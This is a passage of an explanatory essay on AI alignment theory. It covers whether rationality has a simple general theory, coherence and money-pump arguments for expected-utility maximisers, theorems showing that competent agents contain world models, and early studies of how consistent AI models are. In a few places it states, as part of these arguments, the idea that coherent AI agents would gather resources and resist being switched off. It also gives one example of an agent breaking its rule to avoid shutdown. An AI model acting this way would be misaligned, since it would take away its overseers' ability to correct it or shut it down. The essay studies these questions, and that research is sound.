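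The essay grew out of a conversation about morality. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of intuitions, so it was fine if their moral preferences contained some contradictions. A friend replied that this was like adopting the intuition that 51 (3 × 17) is prime as an axiom, and that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thought processes if someone made him far more intelligent. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent could still consist of loosely connected parts, as people do, and that there might be no canonical way to "scale me up". Suppose a man values both honesty and loyalty to his friends. Engineers could give him a better memory, faster deliberation or stronger gut reactions, and each change might lead him to resolve a conflict between the two values differently. If no version is the correct scaled-up version of him, then there is no fact about what he would want if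 he were much more intelligent.

Ngo offered the essay mainly as an explanation of his view, but he did cite as evidence that human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. Realists can point out that people do well at tasks evolution never prepared them for, such as algebra, which suggests they have some general method. Ngo replied that animals can also be fit in new environments. Rabbits flourished in Australia after settlers brought them there, but nobody concludes from this that fitness must have a simple formula.

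His best statement of the disagreement is about extrapolation. In everyday life, people predict each other quite well by assuming consistent beliefs and goals. Researchers who apply this model to a far more intelligent agent may be like physicists using Newton's laws at high speeds, who get good answers until they reach extreme cases. Or they may be like cavemen applying their intuitions about thrown rocks to outer space. Claim C is that they are like the cavemen.

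### Does agent foundations need realism?

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the essay had misidentified the disagreement. He said his view was closer to "rationality is like fitness", and that his research didn't depend much on the comparison. Fitness is messy, but biologists needed the theory of evolution to explain why different animals have so much in common, and Demski wanted a similar theory for agents.

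Biology supports him more than Ngo's comparison suggests. Daniel Filan, another participant, mentioned the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, it says:

change in the average = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness

Suppose half the birds on an island have 10-millimetre beaks and leave one chick each, while the other half have 12-millimetre beaks and leave three. The average beak is 11 millimetres and the average fitness is 2. The covariance is the average of fitness times beak length, (10 + 36) ÷ 2 = 23, minus the product of the two averages, 22, which is 1. Dividing that by the average fitness, the average beak should grow by 0.5 millimetres. Counting the chicks gives the same answer, since there are three with 12-millimetre beaks for every one with a 10-millimetre beak, and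 their average is 11.5.

The equation is as exact as the one for momentum, but it doesn't explain why birds with longer beaks leave more chicks. Biologists have to learn that by watching the birds. A theory of agents could likewise have precise laws whose inputs are hard to measure.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that such a theory would be much use. He could think of few ways the mathematics of fitness affects ordinary people's lives, whereas relativity makes satellite navigation work. Farmers bred better crops and animals long before anyone understood evolution. Filan offered the advice not to take antibiotics unnecessarily as a counterexample. It follows from the theory because bacteria that survive the drug leave resistant descendants. Shah found this plausible. He thought doctors would have discovered resistance without the theory, but later and after more deaths. He concluded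 that even an imprecise theory can help when people have to get something right the first time, which is the situation many AI safety researchers fear.

### A general theory and its instances

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, defended realism more directly. She argued that a general theory can be simpler than any of the things it describes. Geologists can have a fairly simple theory of how continents form and which shapes are likely, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. The coastline is complicated because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those that could exist. Similarly, a human brain has many quirks that come from its biological hardware, its evolutionary environment and accident, but a theory of intelligence would describe the whole space of possible minds.

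Kosoy compared science to a tower. The lower floors hold the most general theories, and each higher floor covers a more specific subject, which takes more information to specify. General limits on computing power, such as a requirement that running time grow no faster than some power of the size of the problem, belong near the bottom. An exact limit depends on the type of computer, so it belongs higher up. The details of a particular AI system are higher still, and Kosoy accepted that they would be messy.

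This answers the argument from messy brains. Thousands of accidents in the wiring of one brain aren't evidence against a simple theory of minds in general, just as the fjords of Norway aren't evidence against plate tectonics. But it doesn't show that such a theory exists. Kosoy argued for that separately, on the grounds that rationality is about how to form correct beliefs, including beliefs about physics, so it is in some sense more fundamental than physics, and we should expect fundamental things to be simple.

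This step is weak. Ngo replied that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, though mathematics is far more complex than the game. Another commenter accepted that rationality might be basic to knowledge but denied that this gives it a simple core. For example, people need eyes to read a thermometer, even though eyes are not simpler than temperature.

Even if the theory exists, it may be too general to help. Ngo noted that an abstract theory of evolution yields conclusions such as "species evolve faster when there are predators around". He expected the corresponding theory of intelligence to show that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, a result that would not make anyone safer. Kosoy offered cryptography as a counterexample. In the 1960s the design of secure codes might have looked too messy for theory, but cryptographers can now show that breaking many of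 their systems would require solving some well-studied mathematical problem. In 1979, for example, Michael Rabin described a code that is provably as hard to break as factoring a large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but mathematicians have been looking for a fast way to do it for a long time.

Cryptography is an encouraging precedent, with two reservations. First, cryptographers prove things about codes they designed, whereas engineers train neural networks without designing their inner workings. Second, attackers have learned to get around the proofs by exploiting things the mathematical models leave out. For example, in 1996 Paul Kocher showed that one could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them.

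### Better algorithms need not be simpler

One commenter said that Ngo's essay had given him "a crisis of faith" in the view Kosoy was defending. He used to think that brains were messy because evolution had made them, and that a well-designed intelligence would be clean. He changed his mind because "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better", and his example was matrix multiplication. Matrices are grids of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying them. For two-by-two matrices, the method that students learn is:

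```
( a  b )   ( e  f )     ( ae + bg   af + bh )
( c  d ) × ( g  h )  =  ( ce + dg   cf + dh )
```

This takes eight multiplications. For matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the same method takes *n*³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do the two-by-two case with seven:

```
p1 = a(f − h)        p5 = (a + d)(e + h)
p2 = (a + b)h        p6 = (b − d)(g + h)
p3 = (c + d)e        p7 = (a − c)(e + f)
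p4 = d(g − e)

top left    = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6
top right   = p1 + p2
bottom left = p3 + p4
bottom right = p1 + p5 − p3 − p7
```

The top right entry, for example, is af − ah + ah + bh, which simplifies to the correct value, af + bh. Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, and hardly anyone would guess the method from the definition of matrix multiplication.

The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, so one can use the trick again inside each of the seven products. With 1,024 rows there are ten rounds of halving, and the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. For *n* rows, the number grows as *n* to the power of about 2.81. Mathematicians have since reduced the exponent to about 2.37, but their methods are far more complicated than Strassen's and have so much fixed overhead that nobody uses them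 in practice.

If intelligence is like this, a more capable mind will be harder to understand than a less capable one, and the most capable mind will not resemble a tidy ideal. Kosoy replied that matrix multiplication may either have a best exponent (most experts guess 2) and a method for approaching it that people can find and analyse, or have an endless series of better methods that grow longer without limit and become harder to find. Kosoy thought people could probably prove the second case if it were true, and would then still understand the problem.

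Part of such a theory already exists. The product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices has *n*² entries, and a computer needs at least one step to write down each of them, so the exponent cannot be below 2. This short proof covers every possible algorithm, however messy.

The commenter still objected that machine learning can produce an algorithm that performs well but has a long description and is hard to prove anything about, and that human intelligence may be another example. Kosoy replied that neural networks are poorly understood because the field is young, and pointed out that learning theorists can already prove how well some algorithms will generalise from their data. The commenter thought some aspects of neural networks might never be understood. Shah noted that existing theory does not give useful bounds for the main successes of deep learning.

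Both seem right about different questions. A theory can set limits on how well any algorithm performs without explaining how a particular one works. Kosoy herself thought it almost a tautology that nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do without running it, and hoped instead for a theory that would classify agents by their general properties. Such a theory would be compatible with claim B, and would count against claim C only if its classes included the AI systems that companies build.

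### Will the theory be usable, and in time?

Shah thought that this was the real difficulty. *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs his case from three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real advanced AI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

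Shah used "levels" to mean layers of abstraction. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits that do the adding. In C, a sum too large for its storage space can come out wrong, so the programmer has to remember a detail of the layer below. If every layer leaked like this, nobody could write a search engine. Shah expected a theory of rationality to leak at least as badly, and he saw machine learning as one layer above it and advanced AI as another.

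Filan objected that people have built successful companies and constitutions on rough theories of management and liberty. Shah accepted the examples but thought the companies and constitutions were only one level above the theories. Filan also observed that layers can be designed to tolerate faults, as when a computer keeps working after some of its transistors fail. Demski answered with an example from computer security, where engineers don't need an exact model of the attacker. They look for a safety argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system actually built, and that an imprecise theory of rationality would not make anyone confident in them.

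The wiki article adds a possible fourth premise, that even a precise theory is hard to apply to AI systems that nobody designed with it. This is probably the most serious problem for agent foundations. Electronic engineers can rely on the theory of logic gates because they build chips out of logic gates. Nobody built a language model out of beliefs and utilities, so researchers would first have to show that a trained model contains anything like them.

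To be useful, a theory must also be ready before the systems it is meant for. Shah agreed with Demski that researchers could learn more about ideal rationality, and partly agreed that this would help people build AI systems they understood better, but he did not believe this would happen in time. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but even more pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without such a theory. He therefore worked on the assumption that there would be enough time, and thought he was better suited to this research than to other kinds. This may be a sensible choice for one researcher, but it is not evidence that the theory will be ready.

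### What the limiting case can teach

In 2020 Ngo responded to Demski's criticism by restating his position, now distinguishing between understanding how something functions and understanding its nature. Electricians can divide 12 volts by 6 ohms to calculate that a 12-volt battery sends 2 amps through a 6-ohm resistor. Georg Ohm published this law in 1827, seventy years before J. J. Thomson's experiments identified the electron. Physicists knew a good deal about how electricity functions before they knew what it is, although they couldn't solve some puzzles until the electron was discovered.

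Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but he now understood that it was trying to discover what intelligence is, which he considered a reasonable aim. He objected to the method of analysing what happens as intelligence increases without limit, citing AIXI, logical induction and decision theory as examples. Einstein had learned a lot from thought experiments about extreme speeds, but Ngo doubted that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that lived arbitrarily long or had arbitrarily many children. He allowed that Malthus, who reasoned about populations growing unchecked, might be a partial exception. Even now that biologists have the theory of evolution, they have no use for the idea of a perfectly fit organism.

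This split the question into how lawlike the best description of intelligence will be and whether "perfect rationality" means anything definite. Ngo kept the name "realism about rationality" for the view that it does. He thought the core disagreement was over how much we can learn from the limiting case of perfect rationality about the AI systems people are worried about.

Demski partly agreed, and said that his own recent work had been moving away from perfect rationality. But he objected to the inclusion of logical induction, because its purpose is to describe reasoners with limited computing power. He thought his field had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to break it down and fit it into the physical world. Logical inductors still need a vast amount of computation because researchers worked down from the ideal. Ngo answered that this approach would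 not get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, since gamblers and statisticians do well by assigning probabilities and calculating expected values, even if the method has exceptions.

Physicists know when to trust a limiting case because they can measure how far a real system is from it. A frictionless model works well for a hockey puck on ice but not for one on carpet. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far a language model is from ideal rationality in general. The limit itself may also be less definite than it looks. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour can depend drastically on the programming language used to measure the simplicity of environments. With an unlucky choice of language, AIXI expects disaster if it departs from some fixed routine, so it sticks to the routine as long as the routine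 keeps bringing some reward. The definition of perfect rationality is therefore partly arbitrary, and theorists have to add something to it to exclude such behaviour.

### The dispute since 2020

In 2025 a commenter on *Agent foundations* revived an old exchange between Villiam and Ngo about method. Villiam had imagined two groups trying to work out how the planets move. Group A insists that the planets follow a simple rule and tries circles, while group B says that nature is too complicated for rules. Villiam pointed out that group A's successors found the answer, although they had to give up circles. Ngo replied that astronomy was a favourable case for group A, because planets are easy to describe mathematically and nobody could experiment on them. Ngo argued that if the question were what makes people happy or start-up companies succeed, group B could make progress by trying things, while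 group A might spend years refining equations that rested on unjustified simplifications.

The commenter who revived the exchange sided with group B and argued that people remember the elegant theories that worked and forget the many more that didn't. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments lead nowhere either, and that reasoning from first principles has produced a large share of the most important ideas in science. One example aysja gave is Erwin Schrödinger's argument in the 1940s that the hereditary material must be an "aperiodic crystal", a stable structure without a repeating pattern. DNA turned out to fit this description, but chemists and biologists still had to identify the molecule and work out its structure, so the example supports the value of both theory and experiment.

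Altair says he wants a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. His critic Nate Showell replied that the field has persistently failed to connect its idealised models with real systems, and asked to see any such predictions. This request is fair, because one successful prediction about a trained model that people would not have made without the theory would be better evidence against claim C than any analogy with physics or biology.

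AI researchers also disagree about whether intelligence is one thing. Realists hold that it is a single capacity that can be measured in any system, while pluralists hold that there are many capacities, which depend on context and have no common measure. When a model solves difficult mathematical problems but fails at an easy puzzle, a realist may see a gap that further progress will fill, while a pluralist may see a sign that the two tasks never had much in common. Realists tend to worry most about a single superintelligence, and pluralists about separate problems in separate fields.

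Realists can appeal to correlations between test scores. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain it. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found a similar pattern in language models, with a single factor accounting for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores across several standard tests. But Godfrey Thomson had already shown in 1916 that correlations like Spearman's can arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5.

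Even a real general factor would not establish realism in Ngo's sense. People measured temperature long before they had a theory of heat. Intelligence could likewise be measurable as a single number that depends on many messy details.

Some researchers want theory that is not fully formal. The researcher Sahil has proposed "live theory", in which AI systems would help people adapt an informal insight to each new situation and produce any formal definitions needed there. For example, researchers might keep a stock of cases and arguments about deception, from which an AI assistant could derive a suitable test for a particular model, instead of settling on one definition for all AI systems. This would avoid forcing a messy subject into a single set of axioms. But people would have to trust the assistant's adaptations, and they would lose the main advantage of a formal model, which is that anyone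 can derive and check its consequences.

Ngo has written that his position shifted dramatically over several years, and that he now endorses something very close to what he once criticised as realism about rationality. He thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more as they treat physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026), he took seriously the idea that there are deep theories of intelligence still to be discovered. He also described the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical alignment work, and vice versa.

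His new theory is not a return to the expected-utility agent. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025) he proposed to treat an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with different goals, which have to find ways of cooperating. Coalitions can behave in ways that no simple maximiser would. Suppose that one member of a couple wants a beach holiday and the other wants to go to the mountains. They may prefer tossing a coin to choosing either destination outright, because the toss is fair. An expected-utility agent that gave both holidays a value of 1 would also give the toss a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so it could never strictly prefer to toss. (One can rescue the model by counting "the beach, after a fair toss" as a separate outcome, but a model that can add outcomes whenever it fails predicts very little.)

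Realism and claim C are therefore compatible. Intelligence could have a simple general theory, as Ngo now believes, even if the ideal models researchers use today misdescribe advanced agents. Anyone defending those models has to show that agents come to resemble them as they become more capable.

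## Does competence push every agent towards the same simple form?

The best-known argument that competence pushes every agent towards the same simple form is about waste. An agent whose preferences conflict will sometimes spend resources to get things it could have had without spending any. If more capable agents waste less, their preferences should conflict less, and they should eventually resemble the expected-utility agent, however messy they were at first. Preferences that fit together as expected utility theory requires are called consistent or, by many writers, coherent.

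### Four axioms and a money pump

In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The preferences are about lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. (A cup of tea for certain also counts as a lottery.) The axioms are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
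- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of tea to a 30 per cent chance of coffee, provided that the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to nothing, some gamble between tea and nothing is good enough to beat coffee, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to it.

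Suppose an agent breaks the second axiom by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for any swap it likes. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, three cents poorer. After 1,000 rounds it has lost $30. No utility function fits this agent, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).

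An agent that falls for this might just be short-sighted. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore uses a stricter test, in which the agent knows every offer in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free.

### From waste to maximisers

AI safety researchers have built a prediction on such cases. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects it, sets it out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) roughly like this:

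1. Unless an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory, it is liable to choose dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.)
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit expected utility theory.

Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who described the relevant theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". Training gives the second premise some support, because engineers who grade a system on its results will give low marks to a policy that goes round in circles. Natural selection worked on animals in much the same way. Many people who accept the argument make the further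 claim that such agents will gather resources and resist being switched off.

Yudkowsky also expects capable systems to share ways of solving problems. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could be brilliant at mathematics without pursuing goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky said that expecting this was like training a system to drive red cars very well and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. He thought proving theorems and getting things done have more in common than people realise, so people overestimate how easily engineers could build one ability without the other. Ngo expected a system trained only to prove theorems could far surpass humans at it without wanting anything from the world. He cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do some reasoning but was not very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on many memorised shallow patterns,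 and he conceded that such a system might even prove a famous open conjecture.

GPT-3 is now weak evidence for Ngo's view, because newer language models use tools to work through long tasks. But companies trained them to do this, so their success does not show that reasoning ability alone gives a model goals.

### A utility function for any behaviour

According to Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the conclusion of the argument may be empty, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take an agent that always acts in the same way given the same past, and call its rule for choosing actions π. Let a history *h* be a complete record of what the agent observes and does. Then define:

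U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π prescribes at that point

U(*h*) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π is certain to get 1, the maximum, so it maximises expected utility whatever π is. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches. Even the victim of the money pump maximises expected utility in this way, since the history in which it hands over three cents a round scores 1 and every history in which it keeps its money scores 0.

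The function has to score whole histories. If it awarded a point for each correct action, the agent might do better by breaking the rule once to avoid being switched off, and then collecting points for longer.

This utility function contains a copy of π, so nobody could use it to predict the agent without already knowing how the agent behaves. Ngo agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), though he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. He later lost confidence in the definitions he had used.

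Consistency does rule out some behaviour if we restrict what the agent can value. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps, knows exactly where each action leads, and cares only about the state it ends up in. Suppose a robot can get from any room in a building to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there, although it could have ended in the office. So if the robot is choosing optimally, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the office. If it starts in the office, the same reasoning shows that the office is worth at least as much as the kitchen. This applies to every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only for a utility function that gives every room the same value.

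The proof doesn't require a trader or a perfect agent. If the robot always gets within some small amount of the best possible value, the values of the rooms differ by at most that amount. But the proof does require that the robot value only final states, since a robot that also gets value along the way could value staying put. Even then, if the final state includes a record of everything the robot did, a utility function over final states can reward any behaviour, as Shah's does. A commenter on the theorem makes this point more generally and asks why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have the special kind of utility function that makes the result interesting.

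The missing premise is therefore that advanced AI systems will care about outcomes, especially distant ones, that we could describe without listing the systems' own actions. No theorem about consistency establishes this premise, but training might make it true. For example, a company might reward an AI system for delivering working software, a result that may come hours after the system's first action. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that AI systems will be goal-directed, and objects only to deriving this from consistency.

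Grace argues that consistency arguments still describe a force towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't prove that an agent will have goals. AI Impacts (2021), a research project, adds that this force acts only on things that already have preferences of the relevant kind. For example, a delivery robot that wants parcels to arrive but sometimes drives in circles will deliver more of them once it stops circling, whereas a creature that only twitches has nothing to gain from becoming more consistent.

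### Preferences with gaps

Thornley disputes the first premise, arguing that none of the theorems usually cited for it shows that an agent must fit expected utility theory to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Other results do, but they concern beliefs or assume part of what they would need to prove. For example, someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't may pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. She has then paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. This shows a flaw in her degrees of confidence but does not restrict her preferences. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

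Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. An agent can lack a preference between two options either because it is indifferent or because it has a gap in its preferences, which completeness forbids. Making one option slightly better distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if it contains $11 instead. But she might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a gap. She can still choose arbitrarily if she has to, but that does not show that she values the two equally.

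Gaps in her preferences seem to make her vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar, and can swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. She has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so she might accept both swaps. She would then have the egg but have lost the dollar.

Thornley proposes a rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. So after giving up the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she does not prefer the egg alone to the album. Thornley shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps. He also proves that following the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences, assuming that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what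 offers it will get, and can predict its own later choices.

If an extra dollar always adds value, no single utility function over these goods fits this agent's choices in both of the following cases, even though she seems to have complete preferences in each. In the first, once she has the album, an observer would say that she ranks it above the egg alone. In the second, she starts with the album and a dollar and swaps them for the egg, so the rule makes her refuse the album alone. A function for the first case has to value the album at least as highly as the egg with a dollar, while one for the second has to value the egg at least as highly as the album with a dollar. Shah's utility function over whole histories can fit both cases, but a function of that kind can fit any other agent too.

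Shah argued that such theorems exist by proving a small one. If an agent can always say how much it would pay to move from one state of the world to another, and nobody can money-pump it, then it has no cycle of preferences like the one among A, B and C. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than fitting expected utility theory. An agent that can name a price for every move also has no gaps in its preferences, so the theorem assumes completeness. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd and said that critics had raised the underlying objection before.

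Gustafsson's book gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. According to Thornley, the pumps for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences may escape those as well. Gustafsson also argues about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction about what engineers will build.

### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

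The second premise needs its own defence. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales separates the question of whether an AI would avoid exploitation from whether it would maximise expected utility. An agent that follows Thornley's rule might avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. A capable agent might also remain exploitable because the losses are too small to matter.

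Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an agent can lose money through inconsistent preferences even if nobody tries to exploit it. A man who prefers living in Leeds to York, York to Hull and Hull to Leeds will keep paying to move. This is a good reply for conflicts between preferences that are frequent and expensive. But suppose a conflict affects one decision in a million and costs a cent each time. An agent that makes a billion decisions will lose $10, and finding and removing the conflict could easily cost more. Pressure against waste should therefore make agents more consistent about the choices that matter most to their success, but may leave their other preferences unchanged.

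### Consistent preferences need not be simple

Even a perfectly consistent agent need not have simple values. An agent could assign an arbitrary value to each of a million kinds of object, liking one species of beetle slightly more than a certain brand of teapot, for example. It would satisfy all four axioms, and nobody could money-pump it. We would need 999,998 separate numbers to predict its choices, because we can freely choose only the zero point and the unit of the scale.

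Consistency makes an agent easier to describe. There are 190 pairs among 20 objects, so describing arbitrary preferences between them could take 190 yes-or-no answers. If the preferences are transitive and there are no ties, the agent has a ranking, and about 62 answers are enough to find it. For a million objects, the number falls from roughly 500 billion to about 18.5 million. Once we know the agent's utilities, we can also predict its choices among infinitely many gambles. But a list of a million arbitrary entries is still not a compact theory of what the agent wants.

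An agent can also be simple without being consistent, since "it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A" completely describes the victim of the money pump. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Hallgren's view that goals are a kind of compression may explain this connection. "It wants to reach the charger" can replace a long table of a robot's movements, but the twitching creature's utility function is no shorter than a list of its twitches, so avoiding money pumps does not guarantee a shorter description.

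Researchers can measure how consistent a language model's preferences are, but even perfect consistency would not show whether a few values or a million explain those preferences.

### What competence reveals about an agent's knowledge

A different kind of theorem assumes only that an agent is good at reaching goals, not that it satisfies any axioms of rationality. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who observes how such an agent responds to enough different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment, without knowing how the agent works inside.

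The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows the current state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions available. It always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of reaching a goal can fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best agent reaches a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must reach it at least 60 per cent of the time.

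Suppose we want to find out how likely a sticky door is to open when a robot pushes it, and the true probability is 0.3. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. It starts by turning left, then goes to the door and pushes it on ten separate visits, and the door opens at most *r* times.
2. It starts by turning right, then does the same, and the door opens more than *r* times.

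The robot can't influence the door, so it can only pick the more likely result, and its first turn reveals its choice. We repeat the question with different values of *r*. When *r* is 2, the door has about a 62 per cent chance of opening more than twice, so a perfect robot turns right. When *r* is 3, the door has about a 65 per cent chance of opening at most three times, so the robot turns left. The robot switches at 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.3.

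An imperfect robot may make the wrong choice when the two results are almost equally likely. With 100 pushes and a δ of 0.2, it can do so only when *r* is 29 or 30, so the estimate will be between 0.29 and 0.31. By repeating this for every state, action and possible result, we can build a complete model of the environment. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

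|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent with a maximum depth of 101. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 and a maximum depth of 1,001. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a great deal about its environment if its failure rate stays below 1 on very long tasks.

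The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the guarantee still allows an error of about 0.0045 for a perfect agent with a depth of 101, more than four times the probability. Such an agent might treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible, which matters for safety because the worst accidents may be rare.

The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with the next step need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. To open a door on the next step, the agent only needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling, not whether pushing works 90 per cent of the time or 2 per cent.

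Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

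The older theorems about expected utility do not provide this kind of knowledge. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be treated as having particular beliefs and utilities, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the world. Richens and colleagues point out that one could even assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random. Their procedure recovers the real probabilities, because an agent with badly mistaken ones could not be so successful.

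*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The proof then requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn achieves at least half the best success rate on the door goals, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. The paper also shows that goals offering a choice between only two sequences are enough for the proof.

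The extension to agents that cannot see everything is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes notes that the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities. The proof also lets the agent wander at random with no time limit, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if success counted for less the longer it took.

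Real environments are not finite and unchanging, and nobody has shown that a language model has a low failure rate on goals like these. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a model of the world, but not whether the agent uses that model to plan. The theorem also doesn't help predict what an agent will want, because the experimenter supplies the goals.

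Within these limits, it gives a reason to expect competent agents to share some knowledge, however differently they work inside. Two agents that are good enough at long tasks in the same environment must both have learned roughly the same probabilities. There is no reason to expect this knowledge to be simple. Even the small test environment had 100 combinations of state and action, each with up to 20 possible results, and a robot that could find its way around a real city would have to know far more.

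## Do current models behave as if they had one consistent set of goals?

Finding out how consistent existing language models are takes experiments, because theorems can only show what competence requires of an agent. Two lines of research seem to give opposite answers. In one, researchers gave models the same tasks many times, and variation between attempts accounted for a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned. In the other, researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and more capable models made choices that better fitted a single ranking.

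### The survey behind the "hot mess" theory

The first line of research began with a survey by the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He doubted that a superintelligent machine would single-mindedly pursue one goal, because people, the most intelligent creatures we know of, often undermine their own plans. He recruited 14 scientists who had worked in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. The raters judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent, whether they were comparing living creatures, organisations or AI models.

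The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because their instructions combined several questions, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how well the entity avoids undermining itself. The answers to these two can differ. For example, a large company fits no simple utility function, but its many projects need not interfere with one another. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may judge intelligent creatures incoherent because they understand fewer of their actions.

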